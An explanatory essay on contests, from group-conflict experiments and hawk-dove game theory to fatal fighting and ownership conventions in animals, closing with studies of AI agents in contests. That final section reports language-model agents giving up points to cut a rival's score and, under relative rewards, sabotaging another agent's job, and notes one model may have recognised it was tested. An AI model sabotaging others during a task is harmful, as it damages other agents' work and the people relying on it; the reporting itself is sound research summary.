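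When members could see what their teammates had contributed and pay to punish them, the groups spent even more, and material losses reached 869% of the predicted level. Punishment usually leaves a group better off in experiments where people contribute to a shared project, but in a contest it suppresses the free riding that would otherwise limit the waste.

We can't infer from high spending alone whether people want to help their teammates or hurt the other side. In a follow-up experiment, Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2012) first used a prisoner's dilemma to measure how cooperative participants were, then put them into a conflict between groups. They concluded that parochial altruism motivated the fighting.

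In *"Ingroup Love" and "Outgroup Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict*, Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2007) separated these motives by giving people two ways to spend money to help their teammates, one of which also harmed the other group. People contributed almost exclusively to the harmless option. Talking with teammates beforehand increased these contributions but did not make people more willing to harm outsiders.

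The groups in that test had no history of conflict. In *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm therefore repeated it with football fans and supporters of political parties. The fans and supporters were also generally reluctant to harm the other side. But when they could benefit their own group with or without also helping the other side, stronger enmity made them less willing to help.

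The evidence therefore points more towards loyalty than spite. In Konrad and Morath's model, the two are interchangeable because contestants can't help their own group without harming the other. When people can help their group without harming outsiders, most choose not to do harm. This also suggests that giving a group a useful project would reduce conflict by shifting some of its effort from fighting to cooperation.

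People appear to put more effort into defending their own group than into attacking another. De Dreu, Gross and colleagues (2016), in *In-group defense, out-group aggression, and coordination failures in intergroup conflict*, had groups of three attack other groups of three. If the attackers contributed more in total than the defenders, they took everything the defenders had left. Otherwise, both sides kept what they had not spent. Defenders contributed more, coordinated better and survived about 70% of attacks. When members made their decisions one after another instead of all at once, attackers coordinated better and succeeded about twice as often.

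De Dreu and colleagues suggest that evolution and culture may have favoured cooperation in defence over cooperation in attack. A simpler explanation is that the two sides faced different losses. Defeated defenders lost everything they had kept, while failed attackers lost only what they had contributed.

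## When does selection favour fighting to the death?

Differences in what contestants stand to lose also help explain why animals kill their rivals in a few species but not in most. A stag that gives up a fight may mate later, but some male wasps live for less than a week and may never get another chance to mate.

### Hawks and doves

Biologists usually study dangerous fights with the hawk-dove game. Two animals compete for a prize worth V. A hawk escalates until it wins or gets hurt, and a dove only displays, retreating if its opponent escalates. An injury costs C. Equal opponents each win half the time, so the payoffs are:

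| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

When C is greater than V, neither strategy can take over. A hawk among doves wins every prize, while a dove among hawks earns nothing, which is better than the hawks' average loss. If a share p of the population are hawks, a hawk expects p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V and a dove expects (1 − p)V/2. These are equal when

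p = V/C.

If winning adds 100 to an animal's fitness and injury subtracts 400, either a quarter of the animals are hawks, which always escalate, or every animal escalates a quarter of the time. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, conclude that contests between equals are likely to lead to such a mixture. If winning adds more than injury subtracts, every animal always escalates.

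### When the loser dies

If an escalated fight kills the loser, the loser misses out on the F offspring it could have expected to have if it had walked away. The prize, V, is also measured in offspring. Two hawks then earn (V − F)/2 each on average, and a dove that retreats from a hawk earns 0. Always escalating is therefore stable if V is at least F. When V = F, doves and hawks do equally well against hawks, but a dove does worse than a hawk against doves, so doves still cannot spread.

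If the prize is worth 100 and F is 40, a hawk earns an average of 30 against another hawk, so it does better to fight than to retreat, even though each animal would average 50 if none escalated. If F is 400, a hawk loses an average of 150 against another hawk, and the population settles at 25% hawks. Only one contest in sixteen is then between two hawks and ends in a death.

| Future (F) | Share who escalate | Contests that end in a death | Dissipation rate | Average payoff of each |
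|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50 |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 40% | 30 |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 200 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25 |
| 400 | 25% | 6% | 25% | 37.5 |

Deaths are most common when an animal's expected future offspring are worth little, but the waste is greatest when they are worth exactly as much as the prize. In the first row, every contest kills an animal but wastes nothing by this measure, because the loser would have had no more offspring if it had lived.

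Escalating gives these animals the highest absolute payoff available against a hawk, whatever the size of the population, so they do not need to outdo the rest of their population to benefit from it. Their expected losses never exceed the value of the prize. By contrast, the states that Konrad and Morath (2015) model refuse peace offers that would give them a higher absolute payoff than fighting.

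A small population gives animals another reason to fight, since one that retreats gives its opponent the whole prize. If newcomers replace the dead, constant escalation is stable under Schaffer's condition until F reaches NV/(N − 2), where N is the population size. Four animals competing for a prize V of 100 would all keep fighting up to an F of 200, when the damage from each fight is twice the value of the prize.

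### What is the future worth?

*The Evolution of Fatal Fighting* (1990), by Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar, presents a fuller model. It builds on their sequential assessment game, in which opponents differ in strength and find out during the fight which of them is stronger. Each exchange gives a rough estimate of the difference, and the combined estimate becomes more reliable as the fight goes on. An animal gives up once it has enough evidence that it is the weaker one. In a dangerous fight, continuing to gather evidence also puts the animal's later opportunities to reproduce at risk.

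*Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) summarises the result that fatal fighting should evolve when winning now is worth a lot compared with later reproduction. If the loser will have no chance to reproduce later, even the weaker animal has no reason to withdraw.

A short calculation shows how far this goes. Against an opponent that will not give up, an animal that wins with probability q expects q(V + F) from fighting to the end and F from leaving. It should therefore fight if q is above

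F/(V + F).

For selection to favour fighting to the death over a prize worth 100, an animal whose future is worth 400 needs an 80% chance of winning. The required chance falls to 29% if its future is worth 40, and to 1% if its future is worth 1.

The value of an animal's future also depends on how the rest of the population behaves. Suppose every survivor of a contest has a 95% chance of taking part in another. If everyone always escalates, a survivor can expect only about 90 in total from later contests, because each one may kill it. This is less than the current prize of 100, so an animal should fight now. In the same species, a population in which animals escalate only 12% of the time would also be stable. A survivor's future is then worth about 840, and few animals would risk that for 100.

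In this extension of the hawk-dove game, constant fighting is stable however likely another contest is. The more peaceful outcome exists only if the chance of another contest is at least eight in nine, so that an animal that survived every fight would have at least nine contests on average. A few more opportunities are not enough to favour restraint if rivals will make each one deadly.

### Animals with nothing to lose

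Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, found that respect for ownership can make fighting more attractive to the animals it excludes, which he calls the desperado effect. Biologists had explained why territory owners usually keep their territories by supposing that intruders respect ownership and retreat. But if every intruder retreats, an animal without a territory may never get one, so it has almost nothing to lose by risking its life in a fight. A territory also becomes more valuable, because its next owner can expect to keep it.

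For selection to favour fighting to the death, territories must last, animals must be unable to breed without one, and vacant ones must be rare. If a territory is worth 100 units and an animal that retreats has a 2% chance of finding a vacant one, retreating is worth 2. Attacking an owner with a 10% chance of winning is worth 10, even if losing means death. If half of the animals that retreated found a territory, retreating would be worth 50 and the same attack would be a mistake. The same reasoning applies to the owner, whose prospects are just as poor if it leaves. Because an intruder has so little to lose, an owner may not be able to keep it away just by displaying greater strength.

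Other rules can have the same effect if they mean that some animals will lose for the rest of their lives. Grafen gives the example of body size in a species whose adults do not grow. If small adults always gave way to larger ones and only winners bred, the small adults would gain nothing by giving way. A rule of deferring to older animals is different, because young animals can win when they are older, and fighting puts that chance at risk.

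Most encounters between owners and intruders end without a serious fight. Grafen reconciles this with the argument by saying that a sensible intruder would first visit many territories to look for a vacancy or a weak owner, and would leave most of them at once. An observer would therefore record many retreats and perhaps one all-out fight. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the argument hard to test by counting retreats. Grafen also concedes that expected future reproduction is very difficult to measure.

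### Which animals kill their rivals?

Newly emerged honeybee queens come close to the extreme case. At most one of them can inherit the colony, and Leimar and McNamara report that they fight to the death even though they are probably related. The weapons of lethal species also fit the theory. Queens' stings and the mandibles of male fig wasps have evolved to be better at wounding and killing, whereas horns and antlers have often evolved for display and pushing contests.

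In the bowl and doily spider, males fight over females' webs. In *Competitive Mate Foraging in the Bowl and Doily Spider*, Austad mated females with a normal and a sterilised male and found that the first male fertilises essentially all the eggs. Males rarely eat, and predators are more likely to catch them between webs, so a male that leaves a web gives up a large reward and faces a risky search for another. In staged fights, the stronger male won if the female was worth the same to both, and evenly matched males fought for longer. When males were equally strong, the one to whom the female was worth more won. Leimar and McNamara describe a later study that fitted a version of the sequential assessment game to these spiders' fights, including whether they ended in a lethal injury or a retreat. This fit is better evidence than the existence of deadly fights alone, although fitting a model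 to existing data is an easier test than predicting new data.

In many fig wasp species, wingless males mate inside the fig where they grew up, before the females fly away. Males of some species have armoured bodies and large mandibles that can cut off a rival's head, while males of others never fight. Across 25 species, the share of males with severe injuries ranged from under 1% to 48%. Injuries were worse in species with fewer females per fig, where each mating makes up more of a male's lifetime success. But the number of females accounted for only about 28% of the variation in injuries, after allowing for shared ancestry.

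*Polymorphism and fighting in male fig wasps* gives another explanation for the differences, concluding that where males mate is the main influence on their bodies and behaviour. It found that fighting species generally mate in the open cavity of the fig, whereas peaceful ones mate inside the small galls where females develop, or outside the fig. The two explanations are compatible, since a male may gain more from killing a rival where both have access to the same females.

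Some males of the parasitic nematode *Steinernema longicaudum*, the founders, enter a new insect host as juveniles, with few competitors. Others belong to later generations that grow up in the dead host among many males. Zenner, O'Callaghan and Griffin (2014), in *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway*, raised both kinds alone in drops of insect blood and then paired males of the same kind. Within 24 hours, at least one male had died in 58% of the 83 pairs of founders, but only 13% of the 96 pairs of later-generation males. About 3% of males left alone died.

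A founder that kills its few rivals can monopolise the females in a host that may produce 300,000 worms. Later generations of males would have to defeat many more opponents for the same advantage. They are also more likely to meet their brothers, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of rivals or kinship led to their restraint. Isolation and the small drops may have made the founders unusually violent, but 55% of males also died when several grew up together with females. In whole wax moth larvae, 12% of males died, compared with 3% of females.

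### Crowds and brothers

More rivals mean more encounters, but a male gains less by killing one if many others remain, and those others can mate while he fights. In the nematodes' insect hosts, male mortality averaged over 20% when there were up to 50 males and was lower in more crowded hosts. This difference appeared only when Zenner and colleagues divided the hosts at 50 males, and the seven density groups did not differ significantly overall. In the drops of blood, extra rivals did not reduce killing.

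In *Lethal Male Combat of Anastatus japonicus*, Ali, Avila and colleagues (2025) kept up to 32 male parasitic wasps together for a day and found that a larger share died in larger groups. Confinement may explain some of this effect, since males that cannot leave meet each other more often even if they are no more willing to attack. Males fought hardest when a virgin female was present, which fits the theory because males live for about five days and females mate only once. However, adding more females did not significantly reduce the fighting, although it should have if each mating then mattered less.

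*Male-male lethal combat in the quasi-gregarious parasitoid Anastatus disparis* also attributes fatal fights to short lives and few chances to mate. That earlier experiment took place at 28°C, and Ali and colleagues suspect that heat, not fighting, may have killed some of the wasps.

Males of another wasp, *Melittobia australica*, kill most of their competitors. According to the review *Beyond sex allocation*, they fight no harder over virgin females than over mated ones, which are worth less to them. If males compared V and F in each encounter, they should fight harder over virgins. A male with a short life and few chances to mate may do well enough by attacking every rival, but this explanation makes the theory harder to refute.

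Injuries among fig wasps do not fall as males become more closely related, although relatedness should also matter because a brother's offspring carry some of a male's own genes. West, Pen and Griffin, in *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives*, attribute this to males competing only within their own fig. If a male spares a rival, the rival's extra matings come at the expense of other males in the fig, who are on average just as closely related to the male that spared it, so his genes gain nothing overall. Cook, Reuter and colleagues, in *Fighting in fig wasps*, raise the simpler possibilities that brothers rarely share a fig or that males cannot recognise them. Ali and colleagues likewise found no difference between brothers and unrelated males.

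If males can recognise their brothers, groups that contain both brothers and strangers should be the most violent. Killing a stranger then leaves more females for a brother, which is impossible if no brothers are present and unnecessary if all the males are brothers. Sato, Egas and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Male–male aggression peaks at intermediate relatedness in a social spider mite*, using mites from 25 sites between Taiwan and Japan. They put two males that were not brothers in a nest for five days, about 30 times per population, and recorded whether one died. Males from places with moderately cold winters killed each other most often and had the longest front legs, which they use as weapons.

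Sato and colleagues used winter temperature as a stand-in for relatedness because cold winters kill males and so lead to inbreeding. They did not measure relatedness directly, and an earlier test found no sign that these mites recognise their kin.

Pollinating fig wasps fit both explanations badly. Their mothers produce many more daughters than sons, so females are plentiful and males have less reason to compete for them. Nelson and Greeff therefore find it surprising that brothers in these species fight each other.

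## Why are most animal contests settled cheaply?

Deadly fights are rare. In most animal contests one side leaves early, often before the two have touched. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, cite a study of cichlid fish in which intruders retreated without a fight in 95% of cases.

Animals may end a contest early by following a convention, such as leaving a territory to whoever was there first. This works only if both recognise the same animal as the owner. They may also compare their strength, so that the weaker one leaves. This works only if they can judge strength without fighting hard and bluffers don't fool them.

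### Leaving it to the owner

Consider the hawk-dove game with a prize of 100 and an injury that costs 400. If nothing distinguishes the contestants, they escalate a quarter of the time and earn 37.5 each. Maynard Smith and Parker add a rule that depends on an animal's role: escalate if you are the owner, retreat if you are the intruder. Biologists now call this the bourgeois strategy. Suppose that each animal is the owner in half of its contests, and that owners are no stronger than intruders and value the territory no more. Against a bourgeois opponent, the payoffs are:

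| Strategy | Payoff as owner | Payoff as intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Hawk | 100 | −150 | −25 |
| Dove | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Reverse rule (escalate if intruder, retreat if owner) | 50 | −150 | −50 |

In general, a hawk earns (3V − C)/4 against bourgeois animals, where V is the value of the prize and C is the loss from injury. Bourgeois animals earn V/2 against each other, so the hawk does worse whenever C is greater than V. Bourgeois animals can also take over the original mixture of hawks and doves, because they do as well as everyone else against hawks and doves and better when they meet each other. Contests then involve no losses, whereas before the losses equalled a quarter of the prize.

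The convention saves even more in a war of attrition, where two animals' combined losses would otherwise equal the full value of the prize on average. If owners are ready to keep waiting past the point where an intruder would lose more than the prize is worth, the intruder does best to leave at once.

This restraint is weaker in small populations, because an intruder that escalates benefits from harming the owner. The convention is stable only if an injury reduces fitness by more than N/(N − 2) times what the prize adds, the same threshold as for constant fighting to the death. In a population of two, no injury is severe enough to make it stable.

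### Why do owners not give way?

The reverse rule is also stable when an injury would do more harm than the prize would do good. If every intruder escalates and every owner retreats, contests again end without a fight, and an owner that stays gets into a fight it would do better to avoid. Yet the rule is almost unknown in nature. Kokko and colleagues know of only two species in which observers have reported it, a social spider and, in captivity, a fish called the goldeye.

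Maynard Smith suggested that a population in which owners give way to intruders would have no time to breed, because every displaced owner would go on to displace another. This waste alone would not make the rule unstable. An owner that refused to leave would still have to fight an intruder that expected it to go, and if injuries are serious enough, the owner does better to leave.

According to *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, the hawk-dove game can't satisfactorily explain the missing reverse rule unless something else distinguishes owners from intruders, such as how much they value the property. Kokko and colleagues offer an explanation that needs no such difference. They model a population of territory owners and floaters, which are animals without a territory. When an owner dies, the nearest floater takes its place. Floaters also visit occupied territories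 and fight the owner if both are willing. Because fights can kill the loser, the amount of fighting affects how many floaters there are and how soon each can expect a vacancy.

Suppose that owners and floaters both have a natural death rate of 0.5 per period, where one period is the time an owner needs to produce one offspring. Suppose also that each floater visits ten territories per period and that half of all fights kill the loser. If floaters never challenge owners, the model has one floater for every territory, and the average wait for a vacancy is two periods. If every visit leads to a fight, there is only one floater for every 11 territories, and the average wait is less than a fifth of a period. With such a short wait, some floaters do better by waiting than by fighting.

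Owners have no such reason to hold back. Fighting reduces the number of floaters, so an owner that keeps its territory will face fewer challenges later, which makes the territory worth more. In this example, owners always defend and floaters sometimes challenge, a pattern Kokko and colleagues call partial respect. Partial respect also explains why floaters visit occupied territories, which would be pointless if they always retreated.

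Kokko and colleagues drew 1,000 random combinations of death rates, visiting rates and fighting risks to see where evolution would usually lead from a population in which everyone fights. The population evolved full or partial respect for owners in 592 cases and kept fighting in 398. It evolved the reverse rule in only ten, and in those the owners' natural death rate averaged 44 times that of floaters. The reverse rule is still stable whenever full respect is, so the result depends on assuming that the ancestors fought over everything. That assumption seems reasonable for a species that has not yet evolved any convention.

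The 398 cases show that owners have to fight, because floaters challenge every one of them, when floaters die young, rarely find a territory and risk little in a fight, and when owners live long and so leave few vacancies. In the example above, this happens if only one fight in ten kills the loser.

Owners' readiness to defend and intruders' caution can also reinforce each other. Hinsch and Komdeur (2017) show in *Punish the thief* that if some owners defend more fiercely than others and intruders can tell which, selection favours intruders that avoid the fierce ones. This avoidance makes fierceness more useful to owners. Defence can then benefit owners by deterring intruders, even if it rarely stops a theft in progress.

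### When one side has more to gain or is stronger

Most real contestants differ in ways that matter. Suppose that a territory is worth 120 to one animal, which has already built a nest there, and 80 to the other. Both know this, and each loses 1 for every minute it waits. If animals ignored the difference, they would be prepared to wait 100 minutes on average and would gain nothing on average. Maynard Smith and Parker show that a mutant can then spread by waiting when it has more to gain and leaving at once when it has less. If it is prepared to wait 100 minutes, it gains about 6 per contest on average. A mutant that follows the reverse rule, waiting only when it has less to gain, loses about 6, so that rule can't spread in this population.

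Once the sensible rule is common, contests end immediately. An animal with 80 at stake has no reason to stay if its rival is ready to wait longer than 80 minutes. The reverse rule would also be stable once everyone followed it, but only if animals with 80 at stake were ready to wait longer than 120 minutes.

Occasional mistakes prevent a rule that favours the animal with less to gain from being stable. *The Asymmetric War of Attrition* (1982), by Peter Hammerstein and Geoffrey Parker, analysed contests with such mistakes. Suppose the prize is worth 80 to one animal and 120 to the other, each loses 1 per minute of waiting, and animals stay when they believe they have less to gain. Sometimes both believe this, and one of them is wrong. The prize is then worth 100 to them on average, so each waits for a random time with a mean of 100 minutes. An animal with 120 at stake would lose an average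 of 100 outlasting such a rival, so it gains 20 by refusing to give way. If animals instead stayed when they believed they had more to gain, an animal with 80 at stake would lose 20 by refusing to give way.

A difference in strength can prevent fights that equal rivals would have. Suppose the prize adds 100 units of fitness and an injury removes 50. Equally strong animals always escalate. But if one animal has a 75% chance of winning, the other would lose 12.5 units on average by fighting, so it leaves. The reverse rule, under which the stronger animal gives way, becomes stable only if an injury removes more than 300 units.

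#### Differences that nobody can see

Nalebuff and Riley argue that a contest's outcome need not follow from what is at stake. In their model, each contestant knows only its own value for the prize, and contestants belong to two recognisable classes, such as older and younger animals, that need not differ in anything that affects payoffs. In one equilibrium the classes behave alike, but in infinitely many others one class is more persistent.

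Suppose values range evenly from 0 to 200 in both classes. In one of these equilibria, an older animal with a value of 100 waits as long as a younger one with a value of 180. Nalebuff and Riley's formulas imply that older animals then win 82% of contests between the classes. The two contestants together spend 42 on average, compared with 67 when the classes behave alike. The saving goes entirely to the older animals, whose average gain per contest rises from 33 to 71, while that of the younger animals falls from 33 to 8.

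An irrelevant difference between contestants can therefore reduce spending, but the theory does not predict which class will win or how much spending will fall. The less persistent class does not always give way, since a young animal that values the resource highly enough will mount a serious challenge.

Nalebuff and Riley also describe a condition that would leave only one equilibrium. If a small share of animals become enraged and never give in, and the two classes are otherwise alike, both classes must behave the same way. Average spending in the example would then return to about 67.

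### Finding out who is stronger

Animals often can't judge a rival's strength until the contest has begun. In Enquist and Leimar's sequential assessment game, first published in 1983, the animals find out as they fight, which Leimar and McNamara compare to estimating an average from a sample. If each exchange of blows, pushes or displays measures the difference in strength with a random error of standard deviation σ, the average of n exchanges has a standard error of

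σ/√n.

Suppose the true difference in strength is 1 and σ is 2. After one exchange, the weaker animal has a 31% chance of appearing stronger. This falls to 16% after four exchanges and 2% after 16. One bad exchange is weak evidence, so at first an animal gives up only if its estimate of its relative strength is very low. This threshold rises as evidence accumulates. Halving the difference in strength quadruples the number of exchanges needed for the same reliability, so contests between well-matched rivals should last longest.

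Maynard Smith and Parker had already found this pattern in a simpler model, in which contests last up to five rounds and losing each round reduces fitness twice as much as losing the one before. If the stronger animal wins every round, the weaker one leaves after its first defeat. If the stronger wins 70% to 80% of rounds, a losing animal holds out until the third. Between equals, defeats carry no information, and 72% of animals continue until the fourth round.

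Animals can limit effort and injury by first assessing each other in easy, low-risk ways. Red deer stags roar at each other, then walk side by side, and lock antlers only if neither has left. According to Leimar and McNamara, contests between male *Nannacara anomala*, another cichlid fish, broadly match a version of the sequential assessment game with several kinds of behaviour. The fish start with displays that take little effort and carry little risk, and use more strenuous or dangerous, but more informative, behaviour later, when the rivals are similar in strength.

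### How long should a contest last?

In the sequential assessment game, contestants learn how they compare with each other, which biologists call mutual assessment. Under self-assessment, an animal continues until it reaches the limit of what it will endure, whatever its rival's strength. Weaker animals reach their limit sooner, so the stronger one still tends to win, but the weaker one continues to its limit even if it never had a chance. In a third model, cumulative assessment, animals also stop at their own limit, but a rival's blows bring them to it faster.

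These models make different predictions about the length of a contest:

| Model | If the loser is stronger | If the winner is stronger | If both are equally strong, but stronger than another pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment without injury | Longer | No change | Longer |
| Cumulative assessment | Longer | Shorter | Depends on endurance and the damage each can do |
| Mutual assessment | Longer | Shorter | No change |

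Under self-assessment, a contest ends when the loser reaches its limit, so the winner's limit doesn't matter. Under mutual assessment, a stronger winner makes the difference in strength easier to detect. *Modelling animal contests based on spatio-temporal dynamics* explains that equally matched pairs provide a further test, because only self-assessment predicts that contests between two strong animals will last longer than those between two weak ones.

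A stronger winner may end a contest sooner by doing more damage. *What Determines the Duration of War?* therefore warns that shorter contests against stronger winners can't rule out self-assessment when contests involve injury, although researchers long took this pattern as evidence of mutual assessment.

In *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025) combined data on contest length from 36 species. They expected mutual assessment in the 22 species that fight with weapons, where it would prevent the most harm. Instead, as self-assessment predicts, contests in these species lasted longer when the loser was stronger, and the winner's strength had no consistent effect. Of the 14 species with less dangerous contests, five appeared to use self-assessment, five appeared to use mutual assessment, and four fitted neither.

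Those results are averages, and samples differed widely. The average for winners could be near zero because stronger winners shorten contests in some species and lengthen them in others. Animals may also switch methods during a contest. Massote and colleagues cite species that use mutual assessment while displaying and self-assessment once they fight with weapons. Animals may find it hard to judge a rival during a fight, or may have too much to lose by leaving.

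Mutual assessment therefore only partly explains why contests take little time or energy and cause little injury. Contest length is also little help in studying rivals that retreat on sight, because they leave almost no contest to measure.

### Do owners win because they are owners?

The best-known test of the ownership convention used speckled wood butterflies, whose males wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. In 1978 Nicholas Davies reported an experiment in which he caught the owner of a patch, waited until another male had taken the patch, and then released the original owner. The new owner always won the brief contest that followed. *Gintis on the Evolution of Private Property* adds that an owner won even if it had held the patch for only a few seconds. When Davies led two males to each treat the same patch as their own, contests lasted ten times as long on average.

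Later studies had different results. Leimar and McNamara describe field observations in which a male that had left its patch temporarily usually won it back from the new occupant after an aerial contest. In a large outdoor cage, males that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer, which suggests that they fought harder for territories they valued more. Kemp and Wiklund found in 2004 that contests began immediately and that more aggressive males tended to accumulate as owners. Even intruders that don't respect ownership may therefore lose, because the best fighters already hold the patches.

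But a difference in strength doesn't rule out a convention. In one of Kokko and colleagues' examples, floaters challenge owners in about 40% of encounters if all animals are equally strong. If half are born strong and always beat the weak, 94% of owners are strong, compared with 48% of floaters. Floaters then challenge in only 23% of encounters. The strength difference adds to a respect for owners that exists without it. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to record how often intruders challenge as well as who wins.

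An experiment with hamadryas baboons controls for strength more directly. Maynard Smith and Parker report that Hans Kummer gave a male 15 minutes with an unfamiliar female while a second male watched. When the second male joined them, he left the pair alone. With another female, Kummer reversed the two males' roles, and again the first to arrive kept her. The stronger male can't have been the owner both times, so strength alone can't explain the result. The owner may, however, have valued the female slightly more, since he had already put effort into winning her over.

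Across species, owners usually win. Leimar and McNamara think this is probably mainly because they are stronger or more motivated. The baboons show that ownership is sometimes enough without greater strength, but the butterflies are no longer good evidence of a pure convention.

### When the brakes fail

A convention breaks down when both animals have reason to think they are the owner. Maynard Smith and Parker describe an experiment by Gilbert with swallowtail butterflies, whose males occupy hilltops where females come to mate. An intruder normally retreats quickly. Gilbert let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days, keeping each in the dark while the other held it. After two weeks he released both on the same day, and they had a long, damaging fight.

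Animals may also fight if each thinks it is the larger. Whether they avoid this depends more on how accurately they see the difference than on how well the difference predicts who would win. Two rams that can both see whose horns are longer can settle a contest that way, even if longer horns are little help in a fight. Moderate errors do not make such a rule unstable. In one of Maynard Smith and Parker's models, large animals always beat small ones, but a third of size judgements are wrong. If the prize is worth 100, escalating against apparently smaller rivals and retreating from apparently larger ones is stable when the harm from injury is between about 21 and 1,800 on the same scale. Fights still occur when both animals think they are the larger.

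If looking strong is enough to win, selection favours bluff, such as a mane that makes an animal look larger than it is. Suppose the prize adds 100 to an animal's payoff and an injury subtracts 400. An animal that looks one size larger but still acts on its true size gains an average of 62.5 instead of 37.5 against an equal, and 37.5 instead of nothing against a rival one size larger. Bluff spreads if rivals can't detect it.

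Detecting a bluff does not always help, because an animal that sees through one may get hurt fighting an equal in a contest that others would have settled by appearance. In Maynard Smith and Parker's model, if misleading appearances hide differences in strength as often as they create false ones, the ability to detect bluff spreads only when the harm from an injury is less than twice the value of the prize. Some signals are harder to fake. A weak stag can't roar like a strong one, and Enquist has argued that an animal that exaggerates its willingness to fight risks an attack from a rival that is willing.

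The desperado effect shows that neither brake restrains an animal with almost nothing to lose by fighting. Massote and colleagues suggest that this explains their unexpected result, because weapons may evolve in species where an animal that loses a contest loses most of its chance to reproduce. Red grouse fit this explanation less well. Males that fail to get a territory in autumn usually die in winter, and more aggressive males get larger territories. Yet Maynard Smith and Parker saw no obvious increase in injuries among aggressive males and could not say what stops their aggression from rising further.

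## How do AI agents behave in contests and auctions?

Animals inherit the habits that end most of their contests early, whereas AI agents get their habits from training and from people's instructions. Most agents tested so far are language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They read the rules and reply with a bid or another action. When told to earn as much as possible for themselves, they mostly spend near or below the Nash level, but many harm a rival when their reward depends on being ahead. No published experiment appears to have tested how selection on relative payoff would change their behavior in a contest.

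### How much do they spend?

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a game where agents bid for shares of a network's capacity. The game is a Tullock contest with r = 1 and a shared prize. With two agents and a prize of 2, the Nash bid is 0.5 each, and the evolutionarily stable bid is 1. Agents told to maximise only their current-round earnings settled at the Nash equilibrium, with combined bids equal to half the prize.

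In another version, the agents were told that the game would last ten rounds and that they would all gain if they lowered their bids together. Over three trials, their bids fell far below the Nash level. One agent chose a bid of 0.1 and held it. If every agent bid 0.1, they would use up only 10% of the prize and earn 0.9 each instead of 0.5. Yao and colleagues conclude that such agents tend to cooperate, but the instructions nearly gave them the strategy, including how to punish a rival that bid high. Agents that had a long horizon without this advice changed their bids slowly, and their final bids depended on their opening bids.

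All-pay auctions have had less attention. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports on more than 1,000 auctions of various kinds, run mainly with OpenAI's now-old GPT-4 models. The all-pay auctions had three bidders, each with a private value between 0 and 99, in five experiments of 15 rounds. Only two of the 225 bids were above the bidder's own value.

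That rules out the most reckless bidding, but it doesn't show that the bidders stayed near the Nash level, because Nash bids in this auction are far below value. The Nash bid for a value of v is 2v³/(3 × 99²), which is about 8.5 for a value of 50. A bid of 40 would be almost five times that and still be below value.

Simpler learning programs that adjust their bids to raise their own payoff also reach Nash equilibrium. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) reports that several such methods converged within two seconds in two-player Tullock contests with r at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. At r = 1.5, selection on relative payoff would push two contestants' combined spending above the value of a known prize, but these programs' objective did not include a rival's payoff.

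### Waiting and escalating

In a war of attrition, language models tended to quit early but sometimes held out to the end. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) describes a version with two players and a prize of 5. The first round of waiting cost each player 2, and each later round cost half as much as the one before. If neither had quit by round 30, neither received the prize, and each had paid almost 4. Their combined spending was then about 160% of the prize.

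Untrained models made a notable number of mutual surrenders, especially near the end. After training aimed at equilibrium play, mutual surrenders disappeared, and more contests ended with only one player conceding.

The shrinking costs make this a poor test of escalation. A player still in the game after three rounds has already paid 3.5 and can lose at most another 0.5, so staying is worthwhile if the rival has more than a 10% chance of quitting. Some of the waste was accidental, because the software treated an unreadable answer as a decision to continue.

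The dollar auction would be a better test. Bidders compete for a dollar, and the two highest bidders both pay their bids, though only the highest wins the dollar. Someone who has bid 50 cents and is now second can either lose the 50 cents or raise the bid. Whoever is in second place after each new bid faces the same choice, even when the bids exceed a dollar. There seems to be no solid evidence on how current models play it.

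### When the reward is being ahead

Some models give up points of their own to reduce a rival's score. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) had eight models from 2025 choose between allocations of points to themselves and another model. In one version, the best option for the chooser gave it 5 points and the other model 7. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 always chose the option that gave them 4 and the other model 2. They justified this choice in ethical terms, although it lowered their own score by one point and the other model's by five. Llama 4 Maverick went further and accepted losses to impose larger ones on the other model. But the instructions presented the task as an evaluation alongside a peer, which may have led the models to assume that rank mattered.

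Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, varied the reward directly. Two agents running on the same model each had a job to finish by a deadline, and one of them started behind. It could set the other's job back, which cut that agent's score from 100 to 0. Some agents earned their own score. Others earned 50 points plus half the difference between the two scores, so an agent that was losing by 100 to 0 could raise its reward from 0 to 50 by harming its rival. When the list of available actions included the harmful one and stated its effect, the number of runs out of 52 in which an agent used it was:

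| Model | Rewarded for its own score | Rewarded for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6 | 48 |

A relative reward alone did not lead agents to harm their rivals. When the list left out the harmful action, no agent took it, although it was still possible. The harm was also not spite in the strict sense, because the agent gave up nothing to cause it. The agent that started behind did not finish its own job in any run, so it had as little to lose as Grafen's desperados.

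Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never harmed the rival in 100 runs, although they would have benefited from doing so. The reasons they gave were mostly harm and fairness. Opus 5.5 may have refrained partly because it recognised the test. Training can evidently make a model less willing to harm a rival, but 100 runs can't show that these two would never do it.

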